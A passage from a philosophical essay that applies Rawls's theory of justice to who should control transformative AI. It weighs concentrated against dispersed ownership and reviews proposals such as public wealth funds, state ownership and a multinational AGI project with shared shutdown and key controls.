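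But power is also a primary good, and people would have some share in it under B and very little under D. For B to match D, that share would have to be worth 147.5 units to each person, more than everything else they get from B on average. Someone who cares deeply about self-government might value it that highly. The parties have no formula for weighing power against income, so the difference principle doesn't give a definite answer here.

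The principles that take priority over the difference principle limit how much concentration it could justify. Under fair equality of opportunity, parents could not pass control of the systems to their children, although a public agency that recruited openly might be acceptable. Rawls also thinks monopolies make markets unfair, whether or not they are inefficient, unless they have a special justification, which the huge cost of training AI might provide. So if the political liberties could keep their fair value under a single owner, the difference principle would probably allow a strictly limited form of D and might favour it. The Rawlsian case for dispersing control therefore rests mainly on those liberties.

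### Trust and self-respect under D

Publicity, in Rawls's sense, requires that citizens know, or have good reason to believe, that their institutions follow the principles they have accepted. Citizens can see whether the government has closed a newspaper, but would find it much harder to tell what an AI system would do if its owner gave it an illegal order. A court's experts might need the owner's systems to find out. Under B, rival bodies would have their own experts and systems and a motive to expose one another, which is an advantage provided they can inspect each other's work.

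Stability is a different problem. Rawls says that those who already do best are the most likely to want to change the terms of cooperation, because their positions give them more opportunity. He hopes that a shared sense of justice will restrain them. In a related argument, he borrows Peter Murrell's example of a doughnut chain that could either bargain with each shop and take a larger percentage when it prospered, or permanently fix one percentage for every shop. Fixed terms seem to serve the chain better, because shopkeepers trust it and work harder.

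An AI owner who permanently accepted D's limits might earn trust in the same way. But the chain needs its shopkeepers, and an owner whose machines did all the work would lose much less than the chain would if people stopped trusting him.

Rawls also says that people who don't accept their society's principles may become angry and ready to rebel, or may withdraw and feel that public life has nothing to do with them. He grants that a decent minimum prevents the anger, but doubts that it prevents the withdrawal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the low political participation of poor Americans as evidence, although this has other possible causes. A woman with 55 units under D might be comfortable, free to say what she likes and convinced that no public meeting could ever affect the owner's plans. B wouldn't give her a job either, but it would give her a better chance of influencing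 a decision about AI. That chance matters for self-respect, but it may not matter to her as much as 300 more units in the good case.

### Why Rawls wanted to spread ownership

Rawls prefers a property-owning democracy to a welfare state because, under a welfare state, a few people would control the economy and much of politics. His reason closely resembles the case against D. He also accepts liberal socialism, under which society owns the means of production, but firms compete in markets and their workers may elect the managers. He thinks each society should choose between these two systems in light of its history and traditions. *The Demands of Democratic Ownership* (Thomas 2017) examines the argument that Rawls's principles require liberal socialism.

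His worry about control applies at least as strongly to AI. A factory owner controls one part of an economy, while the owner of transformative AI could control the workforce of every part. But his remedy of spreading capital and skills widely is harder to apply to AI. Someone with a small farm or a trade can earn a living independently, but nobody could do so with an equal share of a data centre divided among eight billion people. Skills also provide less independence if machines do the same work better.

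O'Neill argues that spreading ownership and spreading control are separate questions. He thinks formal ownership may hardly matter if control is already widely shared. He also finds a gap in Rawls's account of liberal socialism. Letting workers elect their managers spreads power within a firm, but it doesn't reduce the power of a dominant firm over everyone outside it. If the few thousand employees of an AI company chose its chief executive, a very small group would still be making decisions for everyone else. Furendal adds that worker cooperatives in the AI industry would do nothing for people who had lost their jobs to automation.

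### How long D's limits could last

Rawls compares regimes by how they would work as designed, but he acknowledges that a regime can also create interests that make it work quite differently. D looks good as designed, but its owner would always have something to gain from weaker limits and could spend decades lobbying for them and helping friendly politicians into office. Furendal fears that AI companies could become powerful enough to undermine regulation in general, and considers this the most compelling reason to change who owns them.

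Even a small yearly risk adds up. If the limits have a 1 percent chance of failing permanently each year, the chance that they still hold after 43 years is below 65 percent. That is roughly the level at which a person with logarithmic utility would switch from D to B at even odds.

B could also break down if one organization absorbed the others or they all formed a cartel. But this would require several organizations to agree, or one to defeat others that had the means to resist. Under D, a single organization needs only to outlast the courts. That makes B safer if the two are equally well designed, though a badly designed B could easily fail sooner than a well-designed D.

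### Shares, state ownership and public funds

B does not specify which bodies would share control. Existing proposals for sharing AI more widely differ greatly in how many people would have to cooperate to take control.

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a framework set by government. People anywhere could buy shares, the companies would have stronger internal governance, and investors would face less risk of expropriation. This arrangement could spread income across borders unusually well.

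Shares are a weaker way of spreading control. As Furendal points out, managers usually run a company even when it has many shareholders, and some technology companies give their founders extra votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is the controlling shareholder, the chair and the chief executive. Millions of small shareholders could own most of such a company and still be unable to overrule one person. Most of the protection in Bostrom's model would have to come from the governance rules and the government. The model's protection against expropriation would also make it harder to take the systems away from an owner who abused them.

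State ownership removes the private owner but puts AI under the same authority as the police and the army. If a single ministry controlled AI and nobody could stop it, the result would be A with a different controller. Furendal warns that a small political elite could abuse collective ownership if the state were not under democratic control. He also notes that nationalizing Silicon Valley's companies might give Americans more power but would leave most of the world with none.

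A public fund could divide control between the state and private owners. In June 2026 the American senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a 5 percent annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000. The fund would use its votes to block decisions that hurt the public. Seven commissioners would manage it. The president would nominate them from a bipartisan list from Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

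The commission and the private owners would each have half the votes, so they could often block one another, which is close to what B requires. But the same commission would hold half of every large AI company, making the companies less independent of one another. If it decided by simple majority, four commissioners could control its votes in all of them. A president with a friendly Senate might eventually fill it with allies, depending on how long commissioners served. Sanders also wants the public to be able to slow AI down, but the dividend could discourage this because the public's payments would depend on the companies' growth.

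The idea has support outside the left. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) describes the bill as a much stronger version of stakes that members of the Trump administration were already discussing. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders quotes OpenAI and Anthropic in favour of public wealth funds, but the quoted passages are about sharing the gains and do not mention votes. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes the bill as unlikely to become law.

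Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* doubts that a large public stake would produce good results while the very rich have so much political power. It suggests purpose trusts instead, which could use AI for various public aims. Several trusts would be harder to capture than one commission, as long as the same people did not appoint all the trustees.

### Rival companies and a coalition of democracies

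Rival companies under one government provide some protection, because each has reasons to report the others and the government has more force than any of them. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, consider what would happen if the first project to build AGI became so powerful that it governed the world in practice. They think a private company is less likely to reach that position than a government, since its own government could monitor it and take it over. But they expect a company's AI to obey the chief executive or the board by default, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore the board. Competition alone also lets each company use its own systems as it likes. To count as B, this arrangement would need laws requiring companies to get someone else's consent for dangerous uses.

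The philosopher William MacAskill proposes an unusually detailed alternative in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). It is a joint project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would stop training the most advanced models outside the project. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, but major decisions, such as which values to give the systems and when to deploy them, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

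Under these rules, the United States could make ordinary decisions alone. For a major decision, it would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. Those eight could not make any decision without it.

MacAskill and Hadshar use a simple model to show why requiring several leaders to agree might help. Suppose the leader of any democracy has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy. If one leader is in charge, the risk is 20 percent. If four leaders must all agree, it is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, and with six it is about 0.006 percent. The true figures for four or six leaders would be higher, because authoritarian movements often spread from one country to another. If only major decisions require agreement, the risk for ordinary decisions is still 20 percent, so the protection depends heavily on which decisions count as major.

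A would-be dictator might also ignore the voting rules and seize the data centres, half of which would be in the United States. MacAskill therefore adds physical checks. Leaders of every founding country could shut the data centres down. If the technology allowed it, the founders would each hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock it. These checks would suit B well, because they don't depend on the strongest member's willingness to obey a court.

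MacAskill conceded in a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there is "a huge tension" between this plan and his worries about concentrated power. He defended the plan mainly as safer than a project run by the United States alone. One reader of MacAskill and Hadshar's essay objected that no democracy has ever been tested when its leaders could seize so much power so quickly. The reader would prefer to train AI on many small computers with many different owners.

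The parties in the original position would also object because they don't know whether the people they represent live in the nine founding countries, which have less than a tenth of the world's population. Other countries that stopped training advanced models would get cheap access to AI, some of the equity and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. For their citizens, the project would resemble D, because one powerful organization would be promising to respect limits that those citizens could not enforce.

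Forethought admits that the membership is unjust to most of the world, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision. The draft treaty is also temporary, and members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Countries outside the founding group could insist on this deadline more effectively if they held some of the keys, but the United States would then have less reason to join.
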